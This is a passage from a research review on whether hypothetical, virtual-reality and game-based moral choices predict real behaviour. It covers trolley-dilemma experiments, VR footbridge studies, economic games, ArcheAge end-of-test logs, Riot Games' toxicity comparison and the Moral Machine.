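Natalie Gold, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford (2014) found a shift in the opposite direction to the mouse experiment. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes their computer animation, in which participants' choices affected donations to an orphanage in northern Uganda. Participants saw photos and short biographies of some of the children. Five children would lose a meal unless the participant clicked a switch, in which case one other child would lose a meal instead. In the real version, 80% of British and 49% of Chinese participants clicked the switch, while 91% and 73% of those who answered a hypothetical version said they would.

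Real consequences thus made these participants less utilitarian. Colman and colleagues propose that people may treat mice differently from children and pain differently from lost money. Bostyn and Roets add that the meals would not have existed without the experiment, so a child who lost one was no worse off than before. The children were also on another continent and would feel the effect weeks later, while the mice were in the room. Because the two experiments differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference matters.

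The choice of hypothetical scenario can even reverse the result. Gold and her colleagues also gave participants a standard trolley scenario with people on the tracks, and fewer said they would save the five than made the equivalent real choice about meals. The real choices therefore look less utilitarian than imagined choices about meals, which involve the same harm, but more utilitarian than imagined choices about deaths.

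In a 2015 experiment, the three researchers added a footbridge version, in which participants could save five children's meals by dragging a photo of another child into the path of the threat. Fewer participants judged this permissible than judged clicking the switch permissible, but the share who dragged the photo was not significantly different from the share who clicked the switch. Participants' moral judgments were still related to what they did.

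Colman and colleagues also compared moral judgments about real and imagined losses in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (2014), where the victims were quiz participants who could lose their winnings. They report that judgments differed between the two scenarios. Whether victims are real or imagined can therefore affect what people think is right as well as what they do.

### Shares and individuals

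The shares in the mouse and meal experiments can be put on the same scale by converting them to log-odds.

| Choice | Would save the five (imagined) | Saved the five (real) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks to mice, Belgian students | 66% | 84% | +1.0 |
| Lost meals, British participants | 91% | 80% | −0.9 |
| Lost meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% | −1.0 |

The changes are about equally large but go in opposite directions. Adding one unit to every hypothetical answer, based on the results with mice, would make the predictions about meals worse. Researchers therefore have to check group-level agreement for each kind of harm, and none of these experiments provides a way to convert the share of players who spare a merchant in a game into the share of people who would spare a real one.

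Hypothetical choices may predict differences between groups better than they predict the share of people who would act. Both the British and the Chinese participants were more willing to click the switch in the hypothetical version than in the real one, but the difference between the groups barely changed. The British participants were more utilitarian by 1.3 units of log-odds in the hypothetical version and 1.4 in the real one. This is only one pair of groups in one experiment, so such comparisons need testing elsewhere before they can be relied on.

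Plunkett and Greene argue that trolley dilemmas were always meant for comparing responses to different cases. Most people would divert the trolley but would not push the man off the footbridge, and the dilemmas are useful because they reveal this conflict in people's moral thinking. On their view, criticising the dilemmas for failing to predict individual behaviour is like criticising an optical illusion for failing to measure eyesight. This argument supports using the dilemmas to study how people think. It gives less support for using them to predict what people will do, because in the meal experiment the contrast between switch and footbridge was clear in judgments but not in actions.

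The evidence favours a weak link, rather than none, between an individual's imagined and real choices. This link appeared in both the human-shock studies and the Payoff-Trolley game, and the mouse experiment's results are compatible with it. Evans and Brandt also cite a meta-analysis of 82 studies in which a hypothetical measure of altruism reliably predicted behaviour in social dilemmas, including real ones.

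A weak link between imagined and real choices rarely changes the best guess about a particular person. Suppose 80% of people redirect a real shock, including 85% of the half who approved more of sacrifice on paper and 75% of the other half. The odds ratio is about 1.9. With or without their earlier answers, the best guess is that each person will redirect the shock, and it will be right 80% of the time. The answers improve the estimated probabilities, which is useful for comparing large groups, but they don't identify the people who will refuse.

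The participants in these experiments answered several dilemmas as themselves and had nothing to gain from any particular answer. A player's decision to spare one merchant is weaker evidence of what the player values, because it is a single choice and may have been made in character and for a reward.

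## What virtual reality adds to trolley dilemmas

Researchers can give volunteers safe electric shocks, but they have to simulate the deaths in a trolley dilemma, and virtual reality lets them do this. A participant wearing a headset stands on a virtual footbridge and decides whether to push a virtual man into the path of a trolley. Many psychologists call this push a moral action, in contrast to the moral judgments people make on paper. If they are right, virtual choices should predict real conduct better than written answers do.

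### Immersion and presence

*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, describes immersion as being enveloped by a virtual environment and interacting with it. Greater immersion produces more presence, the feeling of physically being in a place. In *Dishonesty Tendencies in Testing Scenarios Among Students with Virtual Reality* (2026), participants rated how much the virtual world seemed to surround them. The average rating was 3.82 with a headset and 1.73 on a laptop.

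Written dilemmas leave out the sights, sounds and time pressure of an emergency. Virtual reality can supply them while researchers still control what happens. *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality* (Terbeck, Charlesford and colleagues, 2021) argues that people respond to virtual events much as they do to real ones. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants followed orders to give strong shocks to someone they believed was real. The paper cites a virtual version in which participants did the same to a virtual person. But people who know that nobody is being hurt have little reason to disobey, so the similar result is weak evidence that they took the virtual victim seriously.

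People can feel present in a virtual scene without believing it is real. Someone standing at the edge of a virtual cliff may feel afraid and still know that the floor is solid. The psychologist Carlos Navarrete and his colleagues put the switch dilemma into virtual reality in 2012. Pucci and Gagliardi report that Navarrete's team called the method an "important intermediate step" and noted that real actions have far greater legal, physical and emotional consequences.

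### Pushing a virtual man

Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, built the first immersive version of the footbridge dilemma. Their first study had 40 participants from Plymouth University's psychology pool, 35 of them women. Half read the dilemma on a computer, along with nine other dilemmas. They had ten seconds to say whether pushing the man was morally acceptable, and another ten to say whether they would do it.

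The other half wore headsets. They first did a control task in which they pushed a virtual object after hearing a tone. Then they stood on a virtual footbridge behind a large man. After 30 seconds, a voice told them that a train was coming. After another 25 seconds, a voice said that they could save the people on the tracks by pushing the man, but that it was their choice. They had ten seconds to push a joystick forward or do nothing. The people on the tracks shouted for help, and the man shouted if he was pushed. The scene continued for five seconds after the collision, so participants saw the result of their choice.

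Four of the 20 readers (20%) called pushing acceptable and two (10%) said they would do it, while 14 of the 20 people with headsets (70%) pushed. The second study used the same method with 60 members of the public. This time, 10% of readers called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it, while 63.3% of those with headsets pushed.

In the first study, the odds of a utilitarian choice in virtual reality were 9.33 times as high as in the answers about acceptability. In the second, they were 15.55 times as high. These are strong results for such small groups, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval for the first odds ratio runs from about 2 to 40.

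Francis and colleagues also measured heart rate at the start and end of each task.

| Average change in heart rate (beats per minute) | Control task | Footbridge dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| First study, readers | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| First study, headset | −4.0 | +5.2 |
| Second study, readers | −1.4 | +1.5 |
| Second study, headset | −2.3 | +5.6 |

They conclude that the headset alone did not cause the increase, because heart rate fell during the virtual control task. But that task had no approaching train, no shouting and no deaths, and these could startle even someone with no moral concern for the victims. The second headset reading also came after participants had watched the collision. Changes in heart rate did not predict who pushed. In a later study that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, the hearts of paramedics and fire commanders reacted less than those of untrained people, yet the two groups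 pushed at similar rates. A faster pulse shows that the scene affected people, but it does not show that they would make the same choice with a real man.

### How much the results vary

Pucci and Gagliardi find a general trend towards more utilitarian choices in virtual reality, but the size of the difference varies greatly. This report relies on their review for two of the studies in the table below, one by the philosopher Bartosz Maćkiewicz and colleagues (2023) and one by the psychologist Indrajeet Patil and colleagues (2014). The table also includes *Would you do it?* by Niforatos, Palma and colleagues (2020), which studied the switch dilemma.

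| Study | Dilemma | Called it acceptable in writing | Said in writing they would do it | Did it virtually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francis and colleagues, first study | Footbridge | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Francis and colleagues, second study | Footbridge | 10% | 10% | 63% |
| Maćkiewicz and colleagues | Footbridge | not reported | 18% | 53% |
| Terbeck and colleagues | Footbridge | 30% | not asked | 43% |
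| Patil and colleagues | Switch | 76% | not reported | 95% |
| Niforatos and colleagues | Switch | not asked | 77% | 82% |

The difference that Terbeck and colleagues found was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). They tested 60 people in virtual reality and 47 on paper, and a study would need about 200 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. Participants had also chosen which kind of study to sign up for, so the groups may have differed from the start.

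Navarrete's team tested 293 people, and about 90% diverted the virtual trolley, a similar share to that in earlier written surveys. Pucci and Gagliardi list this study among those that show the trend, although it found no clear difference between virtual and written dilemmas. Patil's study is also a doubtful example, because his participants saw 3D graphics on a desktop screen, according to *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, so a headset cannot have caused the shift. Participants who answered the written version first also changed their answers more than those who began with the virtual one, who tended to stay consistent.

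Niforatos and colleagues had the same 30 people answer a trolley dilemma on paper and in virtual reality, half starting with each. The person on the side track was a child, a woman, a man, a soldier or an injured man, which gave 150 pairs of answers. On paper, participants answered "Do you pull the lever?", and in virtual reality they made a pulling gesture. They chose to pull the lever 115 times on paper and 123 times in virtual reality. The published test result implies that the two answers matched in 138 pairs, and that in ten of the other 12 the participant pulled only in virtual reality. For this dilemma, the virtual choices therefore revealed little beyond the written answers.

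### What else changes with the headset

A person can think an act is wrong and still do it, or think it acceptable and be unable to go through with it. Comparing readers' judgments of whether a push is acceptable with what people do in virtual reality therefore changes both the question and the medium. Terbeck and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own study. Francis and colleagues largely avoided it by also asking readers what they would do. Those answers were no more utilitarian than the readers' judgments of acceptability, so the change of question cannot explain the difference they found between reading and virtual reality.

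The script is one possible explanation. The written version stated that the stranger would die and the five workmen would be saved, whereas the voice in the headset spoke of saving people and suggested the push. Francis and colleagues accept that this may have drawn attention away from the killing. The voice also told participants that pushing the man would derail the train. Readers may doubt that a body could stop a trolley, and *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* reports an experiment in which people chose the utilitarian action more often when it was plausible. Participants who pushed only because they heard it would work would have changed their beliefs about the outcome rather than their values.

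The cries for help are a less likely cause, because only one of the 14 people who pushed in the first study did so after the shouting began. Francis and colleagues also checked whether using a joystick encourages pushing. They had 40 people answer written dilemmas with either a joystick or keys, and found no significant difference. However, the people with headsets had just practised pushing a virtual object, which this check did not reproduce.

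A common explanation for the shift toward utilitarian choices in virtual reality is that seeing the victims makes the deaths of the five weigh more heavily than the wrongness of pushing. *Simulating Moral Actions* (Francis, Terbeck and colleagues, 2017) found a similar shift without showing any victims. Participants read 15 dilemmas and answered by pushing a robotic arm against resistance or pulling it back. They made the utilitarian choice 54% of the time, compared with 41% among people who pressed a key to say whether they would do it (p = 0.055). Maćkiewicz's team varied how vivid the consequences of doing nothing were and found no clear effect. Both results suggest that seeing the victims does not fully explain the shift.

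In a second experiment by Francis and Terbeck's team, 25 visitors to a public event wore headsets and could push a warm, silicone-covered sculpture of a person's back. Fifty-six percent pushed it, compared with 63.3% who pushed with a joystick in the earlier study, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures do not support Pucci and Gagliardi's claim that physical feedback strengthened the utilitarian trend.

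### When indifference looks utilitarian

The play frame could also increase pushing. Suppose a person's moral difference between pushing and not pushing is −2, so she thinks pushing is clearly worse. With randomness at 1 and no other motives, she pushes 12% of the time if she treats the man as real (w = 1) and 45% of the time if she mostly sees a computer graphic (w = 0.1). In the second case her choices are close to a coin toss, but the increase in pushing looks like a move towards utilitarianism. Even 14 pushes out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of one half.

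But a low w cannot explain the switch results. Most people favour diverting the trolley in written versions of the dilemma. Indifference should bring that share down towards half, but it was as high or higher in the virtual versions. If the play frame matters in these studies, it must matter more in some scenes than in others, or act together with something else.

A second experiment by Niforatos and colleagues suggests that a virtual scene can invite play. Another 30 people interrogated a bomber who would not reveal where his bombs were. In virtual reality, they stood in a room with a ticking clock and a table of torture instruments, and if they tortured the bomber more than three times, they could also torture his innocent wife. A mixture of torture methods made up 13.3% of the choices about the wife in virtual reality and none on paper. Participants may have felt more urgency in virtual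 reality, or they may have wanted to see what the instruments did.

Participants' own accounts give little reason to think that pushing someone in virtual reality predicts what they would do in real life. Terbeck and colleagues asked people whether they would make the same decision in real life, and 50% of the headset group said yes, compared with 57% of those who answered on paper. Some of the headset group attributed their choice to error or impulse, which no one did on paper. Among those who pushed, 27% thought they had made the wrong choice, compared with 3% of those who did not push. These predictions and later judgments may be wrong too, but virtual reality did not make people more confident that their choice matched what they would really do.

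### Separating the causes

To find out what the headset adds, researchers would have to present the same script as text, on an ordinary screen and in a headset. Within each medium, some participants would judge whether pushing is acceptable, others would say whether they would push, and others would have the chance to push. Comparing headset with screen on the same task would show the effect of immersion, and comparing tasks within one medium would show the effect of moving from judging to acting. Terbeck and colleagues suggest parts of this design, including a desktop version and a group that experiences the virtual dilemma without having to act. With 200 people in each of the nine groups, the full design would need 1,800 participants, about six times as many as the largest study of a classic dilemma in Pucci and Gagliardi's review.

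The study would also need scenes in which pushing the man saves nobody. If headsets increase pushing there too, they make people more willing to push rather than more concerned about the five. Another check is to make doing nothing the utilitarian choice. Navarrete's team did this for the switch dilemma, and 88.5% of participants left the lever alone when that saved the five, compared with 90.5% who pulled it when pulling saved them. An urge to use the lever therefore can't explain the high rate of utilitarian choices in that study. Pucci and Gagliardi's tables list no such reversal for the footbridge dilemma.

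Even a perfect version of this experiment would involve only hypothetical choices, because participants would know that no trolley exists. It could show why people choose differently in virtual reality, but not which of their answers is closer to what they would do to a living person.

### Driving simulators

In virtual driving studies, a lack of time or skill is especially easy to mistake for a moral preference. In one that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, 32 drivers had two seconds, in poor visibility, to avoid five pedestrians. Only 43% spared the five when the alternative was to hit one pedestrian, and only 62.5% did when the alternative path was empty. It is hard to believe that more than a third preferred hitting five people to hitting nobody. Eye tracking showed that drivers glanced less to the left and right in the critical moments, so some may never have noticed the empty path. In the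 model, such failures count as randomness, which makes drivers' values harder to infer.

Other simulators let drivers sacrifice themselves. In one study, 70% were willing to do so when five to seven pedestrians were in danger. In another, about four in five risked their own lives when children would otherwise be hurt, while in a third, none of the 15 participants sacrificed themselves. None of these drivers was in real danger, so a high rate of self-sacrifice may show what people admire without showing what they would give up. Francis and Terbeck's team cite a study in which people were less willing to risk their lives in virtual reality than on paper. Immersion may therefore discourage some of the self-sacrifice that people readily choose on paper, but nobody knows how many would sacrifice themselves on a real road.

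*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) is one of the better attempts to separate the effects of medium in driving dilemmas. It reports two studies with six conditions that differed in how abstract the scene was, whether participants used virtual reality and how long they had to decide. None of these differences strongly influenced the decisions. For instance, participants consistently favoured younger people over older ones. This supports using simpler formats, such as those of the Moral Machine website, to study which pedestrians people say a car should spare, although the choices were hypothetical in every condition.

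### Drawings and animations

The way a scene is presented can change people's answers even without a headset. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed traffic scenes to 204 people, mostly students. One group saw black-and-white drawings and the other saw 3D animations. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how relevant considerations such as physical harm or damage to the vehicle should be to an automated car, rather than choosing whom to save.

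In scenes with little danger, people who saw animations gave physical harm an average weight of 3.77, compared with 3.58 among those who saw drawings. They also gave less weight to preserving the car, about 3.1 compared with 3.81. In dangerous scenes, they gave more weight to the pedestrian's moral responsibility, 3.55 compared with 3.12. Gros and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as more utilitarian. Caring more about injuries and less about damage to the car fits that interpretation, because it reduces harm. But giving more weight to a pedestrian's blame or to social status, which also rose, is not obviously utilitarian.

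The animations may also have changed what people thought was happening. Participants recognised scenes designed to be harmless as non-critical 60% of the time in the drawings but only 50% of the time in the animations. If a passing car looks more dangerous when it moves, people will rate injury as more relevant without any change in their values. The two groups also took part about a year apart, and the formats differed in colour, movement and depth, so the study cannot show which difference mattered.

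### From virtual choices to real ones

None of the studies in Pucci and Gagliardi's tables compares a person's virtual choice with the same person's choice when the consequences are real. Francis and colleagues write that they did not aim to predict real-life behaviour, and in their 2017 paper they recommend that future research test whether simulated actions predict it. Until someone tests this, the argument that virtual choices predict an individual's real ones depends on the realism of the experience.

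The mouse experiment also found a shift towards utilitarian choices, which some researchers see as support for the virtual reality findings. But a shift can go in only two directions, so two unrelated causes will often produce shifts in the same direction. The direction can also depend on the comparison. Real choices about orphans' meals were more utilitarian than answers to a standard trolley scenario, but less utilitarian than imagined choices about the same meals. The shifts also differ in size, since the log-odds of pressing the button for the mice rose by 1.0, whereas the rise from 10% to 70% in the first footbridge study is about 3.0 on the same scale. Finally, the agreement is between group results, so it doesn't show whether the people who push a virtual man are the ones who would redirect a real shock.

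Critics cited by Pucci and Gagliardi complain that many virtual dilemmas feel artificial, with unexplained voices, barren landscapes and bystanders who do not react. They also propose an "equivalence principle", under which it is wrong to give people a virtual experience that it would be wrong to give them in reality. By that standard, a footbridge dilemma realistic enough to show how someone would really behave might be too traumatic to use.

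Researchers can avoid this conflict by using milder harms. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants in headsets earned real money based on their own choices and another participant's. Researchers could use a similar set-up to have people decide in virtual reality whether a simulated stranger loses a bonus, and on another day whether a real stranger does. If each person made several choices of each kind, researchers could test whether people who protect the simulated stranger are also more likely to protect the real one, and whether their virtual choices predict the real ones better than their answers on paper do.

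## Games with real people on the other side

If another person controls the merchant on the forest road, robbing the merchant can wipe out an evening of that person's work. The play frame still applies, and both players may have chosen a game that allows robbery, but the harm is no longer wholly fictional, so players have more reason to care about it. The victim can also come back with friends or warn other players about the robber. Fear of revenge and the wish for a good reputation give even an indifferent player a reason to show mercy, so in the model they belong with the reward difference.

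### Dividing money with a stranger

Economists study moral choices in laboratory games with small sums of real money. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) describes the simplest, the dictator game. The experimenter gives one player some money, and that player decides anonymously how much to pass to a second player, who has no say. In the related ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything.

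Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez's *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019) reports an experiment that used the dictator and ultimatum games and also tested how people behaved outside the laboratory. In the 2015 working-paper version, which gives detailed results, 37% of players with £10 to divide gave nothing in the dictator game, but only 3% offered nothing in the ultimatum game. Much of the apparent generosity in the ultimatum game may therefore have been caution about having an offer rejected. An anonymous dictator game played only once removes that motive, although players may still want to look generous to the experimenter.

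### Whether the games predict giving and helping

The 363 participants, mostly current and former students of the University of London, came to a laboratory on three days in one week. On the first day, they reported how often they had done things like give to charity or carry a stranger's belongings. On the second day, they played seven games for money. On the third day, they did an unrelated task and received £30 in notes and coins. As they left, a research assistant approached them with one of five requests.

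| Request outside the laboratory | People asked | Share who agreed or gave |
|---|---|---|
| Help carry two boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% |

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared eight game decisions with behaviour in each of these situations and with donations in the last three combined. Only one of the 48 correlations was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. That correlation, of 0.54, was between how much people sent in the trust game and how much they gave to the children's charity. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the other player decides how much to return.

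Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez suspect that this result was a fluke, and later work supports them. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) ranked 22 areas of life by how closely researchers expect each game to relate to them, based on published papers and a survey of economists. Charity came first for the dictator game but only 14th for the trust game. The one significant link was therefore one that experts had little reason to expect, while the dictator game failed to predict donations.

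The experiment is better evidence against strong links than against weak ones. With 50 people in a situation, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 was only about one in six. Even for the combined donations, from 180 people, it was slightly less than one in two. The request to carry boxes was especially uninformative because only six people refused. Most of the game decisions did correlate significantly with one another, though, so they were not simply noise.

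Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez also reviewed earlier comparisons between games and behaviour outside the laboratory. Wang and Navarro-Martinez report that 39.7% of the correlations in that review were statistically significant and that the average was 0.14. A correlation of that size accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. The true average may be lower, because researchers are more likely to publish a link than the absence of one. The working paper adds that most earlier studies compared only one game with one behaviour, which makes it easy to mistake a chance match for a general pattern.

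### How measurement error hides a link

Random error in single choices can hide a link between a game and conduct outside it, just as random error in questionnaire scores can hide a link with players' choices. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects lasting differences between people, from 0 for pure chance to 1 for a perfect measure. The observed correlation depends on the reliability of both measures:

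observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game measure × reliability of the conduct measure)

If the true correlation is 0.4 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.2. Statisticians call this weakening attenuation. The observed average of 0.14 would imply a true correlation of 0.28 if both reliabilities were 0.5, and 0.70 if both were 0.2. Researchers would need to measure the same people more than once to choose between these figures.

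Averaging several choices makes a measure more reliable, because random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose a single game choice and a single real act each have a reliability of 0.5, and the true correlation is 0.4. A standard formula for averages then gives these results.

| Game choices per person | Real acts per person | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 14 | 0.27 |
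| 7 | 14 | 0.36 |

Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, had participants play three games on seven occasions and report their helpful acts for 14 days by reconstructing each day. Choices in the games correlated only weakly with single acts, but predicted helpfulness much better as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds of play. This is good evidence that the games measure a lasting difference between people. However, participants reported their own good deeds, so some of the link may come from people who like to see themselves as generous and play accordingly.

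Averaging helps more with some games than with others. *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games* reports that combining rounds was especially effective for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. It helped somewhat in a game in which players contribute to a common fund. The Commons Dilemma, a game about a shared resource, related poorly to prosocial behaviour however many rounds or acts the researchers combined.

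Telemetry can supply thousands of choices per player, but that improves only the measure of behavior in the game, not the measure of behavior outside it. In the example above, even a perfectly reliable game record would correlate at only 0.28 with whether someone returns one lost wallet. Averaging also doesn't remove motives that affect every choice a player makes, such as a habit of playing knights or following the morality meter.

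### Making the game more like life

Researchers can also improve prediction by making the game resemble the situation they want to predict. In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested this in three experiments with 440 people. They began with an ordinary dictator game over €5, then changed it step by step. In the second version, the money went to a charity instead of another participant. In the third, participants first earned the money by typing sequences of characters. In the fourth, they could give some of their earnings to an assistant who stood at the laboratory door with a collection bucket.

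A few days later, after another session, participants walked through a university square where an assistant was collecting for a similar charity. Some weeks after that, they received an email about volunteering, and the researchers recorded whether they followed the links.

| Version of the game | Correlation with donations in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
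| Ordinary dictator game | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Money goes to a charity | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Participants earn the money first | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Participants also meet a collector | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Changing the recipient to a charity did not improve prediction. People gave the charity more than they gave another participant, and those who later gave nothing in the square had given it an average of €1.96 out of €5. Prediction improved greatly once participants had to earn the money. Money that the experimenter has just handed over may be so easy to give away that giving it doesn't separate the generous from the rest. In video games too, giving away a coin from a treasure chest may reveal something different about a player than giving away one that took an hour to earn.

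A correlation of 0.65 is very high for two acts on different days, but by the fourth version the acts were almost the same. Both times, the participant had just received cash from the researchers and met a woman collecting for a well-known charity. The result shows that people respond consistently to a particular kind of request, but not that the game measured their generosity in general, since the versions that best predicted donations did not predict interest in volunteering.

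The two real behaviours did not predict each other either. Among 366 people, the correlation between giving in the square and interest in volunteering was 0.02. If a general trait of generosity were the only thing connecting them, it might correlate at about 0.14 with each. Even a game that measured that trait perfectly could then be a poor predictor of either act. A low correlation between a game and one real act therefore does not always mean the game is flawed, because a person's real acts may be only weakly related to one another. To measure how kind someone is in general, researchers need to combine many kinds of acts. They can use a single game to predict one kind of act, but it needs to resemble that act closely.

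### Killing other players before the world ends

In a working paper, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list well-known objections to laboratory games, including that participants know experimenters are watching and that the stakes and available choices are artificial. Online worlds avoid some of these problems because people play for weeks with no experimenter in the room and can lose things that took them a long time to get. Some researchers go further and accept a "mapping principle", the idea that behaviour in online games resembles real-world behaviour.

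Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017), in *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, used this idea to study what people do when their actions will have no lasting consequences. They analysed logs from a test version of ArcheAge, a Korean online fantasy game, which ran for about 11 weeks from December 2011 before the studio deleted every character and all property. The logs contain about 275 million records of nearly everything 81,174 players did, including fighting, trading, building and chatting.

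ArcheAge allows some fights between players but counts killing a member of one's own race as murder and penalizes it. Kang and colleagues expected more murders towards the end of the test, because the penalties mean little to someone whose character will soon disappear. Murders did become more common relative to permitted kills in the last third of the test, though they had also been common at the start, when players were trying out the combat system. Fighting between players in general had declined after the fifth week, so part of the later rise could reflect fewer permitted kills.

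Only 334 players, 0.4% of everyone who took part, committed a murder in the last two weeks. The share among players who were still active must have been higher, because many participants had already stopped playing. Kang and colleagues sorted the 334 into four groups by their activities. One group murdered far more in the final period than before, while others had been killing throughout. The end of the world therefore seems to have made some existing killers more violent, but few players went from peaceful to murderous.

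To see how individuals changed, the researchers compared each player's last day in the game with that player's earlier average. They counted an action as unusually frequent if it exceeded the average by more than two standard deviations. They included only people who had logged in on at least five days, which left 28% of the players and skewed the sample towards heavier users.

| Behaviour on the last day | Players who left early | Players who stayed to the end |
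|---|---|---|
| Sending and receiving mail | Among the top two increases | Among the top two increases |
| Killing other players | Sixth in the ranking of increases | 48th in the ranking of increases |
| Deleting their own characters | Third in the ranking of increases | Not in the top ten |
| Gaining levels and completing quests | Among the largest decreases | Among the largest decreases |

The players who left early were the ones who turned to killing, although the characters of those who stayed had no future either. Kang and colleagues suggest that people who leave have lost their attachment to the game and their sense of responsibility, while those who stay remain loyal to it. Public chat did not become more negative, and those who stayed formed more groups and traded more items on the last day, perhaps to say goodbye to people they liked.

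The behaviour of the early leavers is hard to interpret because everyone who stayed knew when the test would end, whereas researchers can identify an early leaver's last day only afterwards. A player might have lost a series of fights, killed someone in anger and quit in disgust that evening. In that case, the fighting led to the departure rather than the other way round. The increase in deleted characters suggests that some early leavers planned their exit, but it doesn't show how many of the killers were among them. The rankings also don't show what share of either group killed anyone.

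For players who stayed, the end of the test removed most of the punishment for murder but also most of the harm. A victim on the last day lost only a character that the studio was about to delete. In the model, the reward difference and the moral difference both shrink, so someone with strong morals might have killed for fun because it no longer hurt anyone much. Players who killed nobody may have preferred to spend the evening with friends, and some may have expected to meet the same people again in another test before the game's launch.

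The study is evidence against the idea that only fear of in-game penalties keeps most players from killing one another, but it can't show how people would behave if a real community were about to end. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that only characters died and that it would be naive to claim an exact match with the real world. They also describe an accidental plague in World of Warcraft, during which some players deliberately infected others or sold fake cures, while others healed the sick or isolated themselves. People might do all these things in a real epidemic, but we can't tell from this whether the players who sold fake cures would cheat anyone outside the game.

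Nobody can answer that question from the ArcheAge logs either, because the researchers received the logs without names and their agreement with the studio bars them from identifying the players.

### Comparing game records with work records

Game companies know how people play but rarely how they behave elsewhere. Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?* describes how Riot Games, maker of the team game League of Legends, hired researchers to study the social behaviour of its 67 million players. Riot also had personnel records for its own employees, who all played the game.

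Riot, the developer of League of Legends, examined every employee's play over the preceding 12 months and reported that "toxic" behaviour (abuse and hostility towards others) in the game correlated with toxic behaviour at work. Of the employees it had let go in the previous year, 25% had been unusually toxic in the game. The most common problems were snide comments and bossy language, and some employees had used their position at Riot to intimidate other players. Google published an account of the comparison in a case study for re:Work, its human-resources project, and Rock Paper Shotgun's *League Of Legends* quotes it at length.

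The 25% figure alone does not establish a link, because the quoted account omits how many of the employees who kept their jobs were just as toxic. If a hypothetical company dismissed 40 of its 1,000 employees in a year, ten of them toxic players, the figure would be 25% regardless of how many of the remaining 960 were toxic.

| Toxic players among the 960 who stay | Toxic players dismissed | Other employees dismissed | Odds ratio |
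|---|---|---|---|
| 48 (5%) | 10 of 58 (17%) | 30 of 942 (3%) | 6.3 |
| 240 (25%) | 10 of 250 (4%) | 30 of 750 (4%) | 1 |

Riot called the toxicity "unusually high", which suggests that it affected fewer than a quarter of the staff, so some link is plausible. But the account leaves out how Riot set the threshold, whether "unusual" meant compared with other employees or with players in general, how many people Riot dismissed, and how large the correlation was.

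Dismissal is a crude measure of how someone treats colleagues, since companies also dismiss people for poor work. It is especially doubtful at Riot. Engadget's *How Riot Games' new team plans to curb trolling before it begins* (2020) describes a 2018 investigation by the gaming site Kotaku in which employees reported frequent harassment and discrimination based on gender. If Riot tolerated some of that behaviour, its personnel records don't identify everyone who treated colleagues badly, and the people left out may or may not have been toxic in the game.

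Riot then picked out the 30 most toxic employees, all in fairly junior jobs, and confronted them about their behaviour in the game. According to Engadget's *Riot used 'League of Legends' chat logs to spot bad staff* (2016), the chat logs contributed to the decision to dismiss some who had already presented serious problems. These later dismissals can't confirm the original finding, because they were based partly on game behaviour. Riot's head of talent said that nearly everyone was appalled at their own behaviour, and some wrote essays promising to become better people. Their shame may mean that the insults never reflected what they valued, but they also had a strong reason to sound ashamed in front of their employer.

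The comparison also involves behavior unlike choices in story games. An insult in League of Legends reaches a real teammate, and an employee who uses a job at Riot to threaten a player is already misbehaving as an employee. A link between such behavior and misconduct in the office would not imply that people who rob fictional merchants treat colleagues badly. No newer study appears to have matched players' telemetry with independent records of their offline behavior.

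Riot nevertheless experimented with using game behaviour in hiring. It asked applicants for their player names and tried marking each applicant red, yellow or green for recruiters, with sample chat logs for those marked red. Even if toxic players are much more likely to be dismissed, as in the first row of the table, 48 of the 58 toxic players keep their jobs that year. A recruiter who rejected every toxic player would turn away almost five people who would have kept their jobs for each one the company would have dismissed.

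## Who is in the data and which answers they can give

Riot's comparison covered only its own employees, so the result may not hold for other players. Much larger datasets can have the same weakness. The best-known one comes from the Moral Machine, a public website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. With that many decisions, the worldwide averages contain very little chance error, but they can still mislead if the visitors differ from other people or could not give the answer they wanted.

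### Thirteen accidents

Every dilemma starts with a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. One picture shows who dies if the car stays on course, and another shows who dies if it swerves. Each group has between one and five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. The user clicks on the outcome they prefer.

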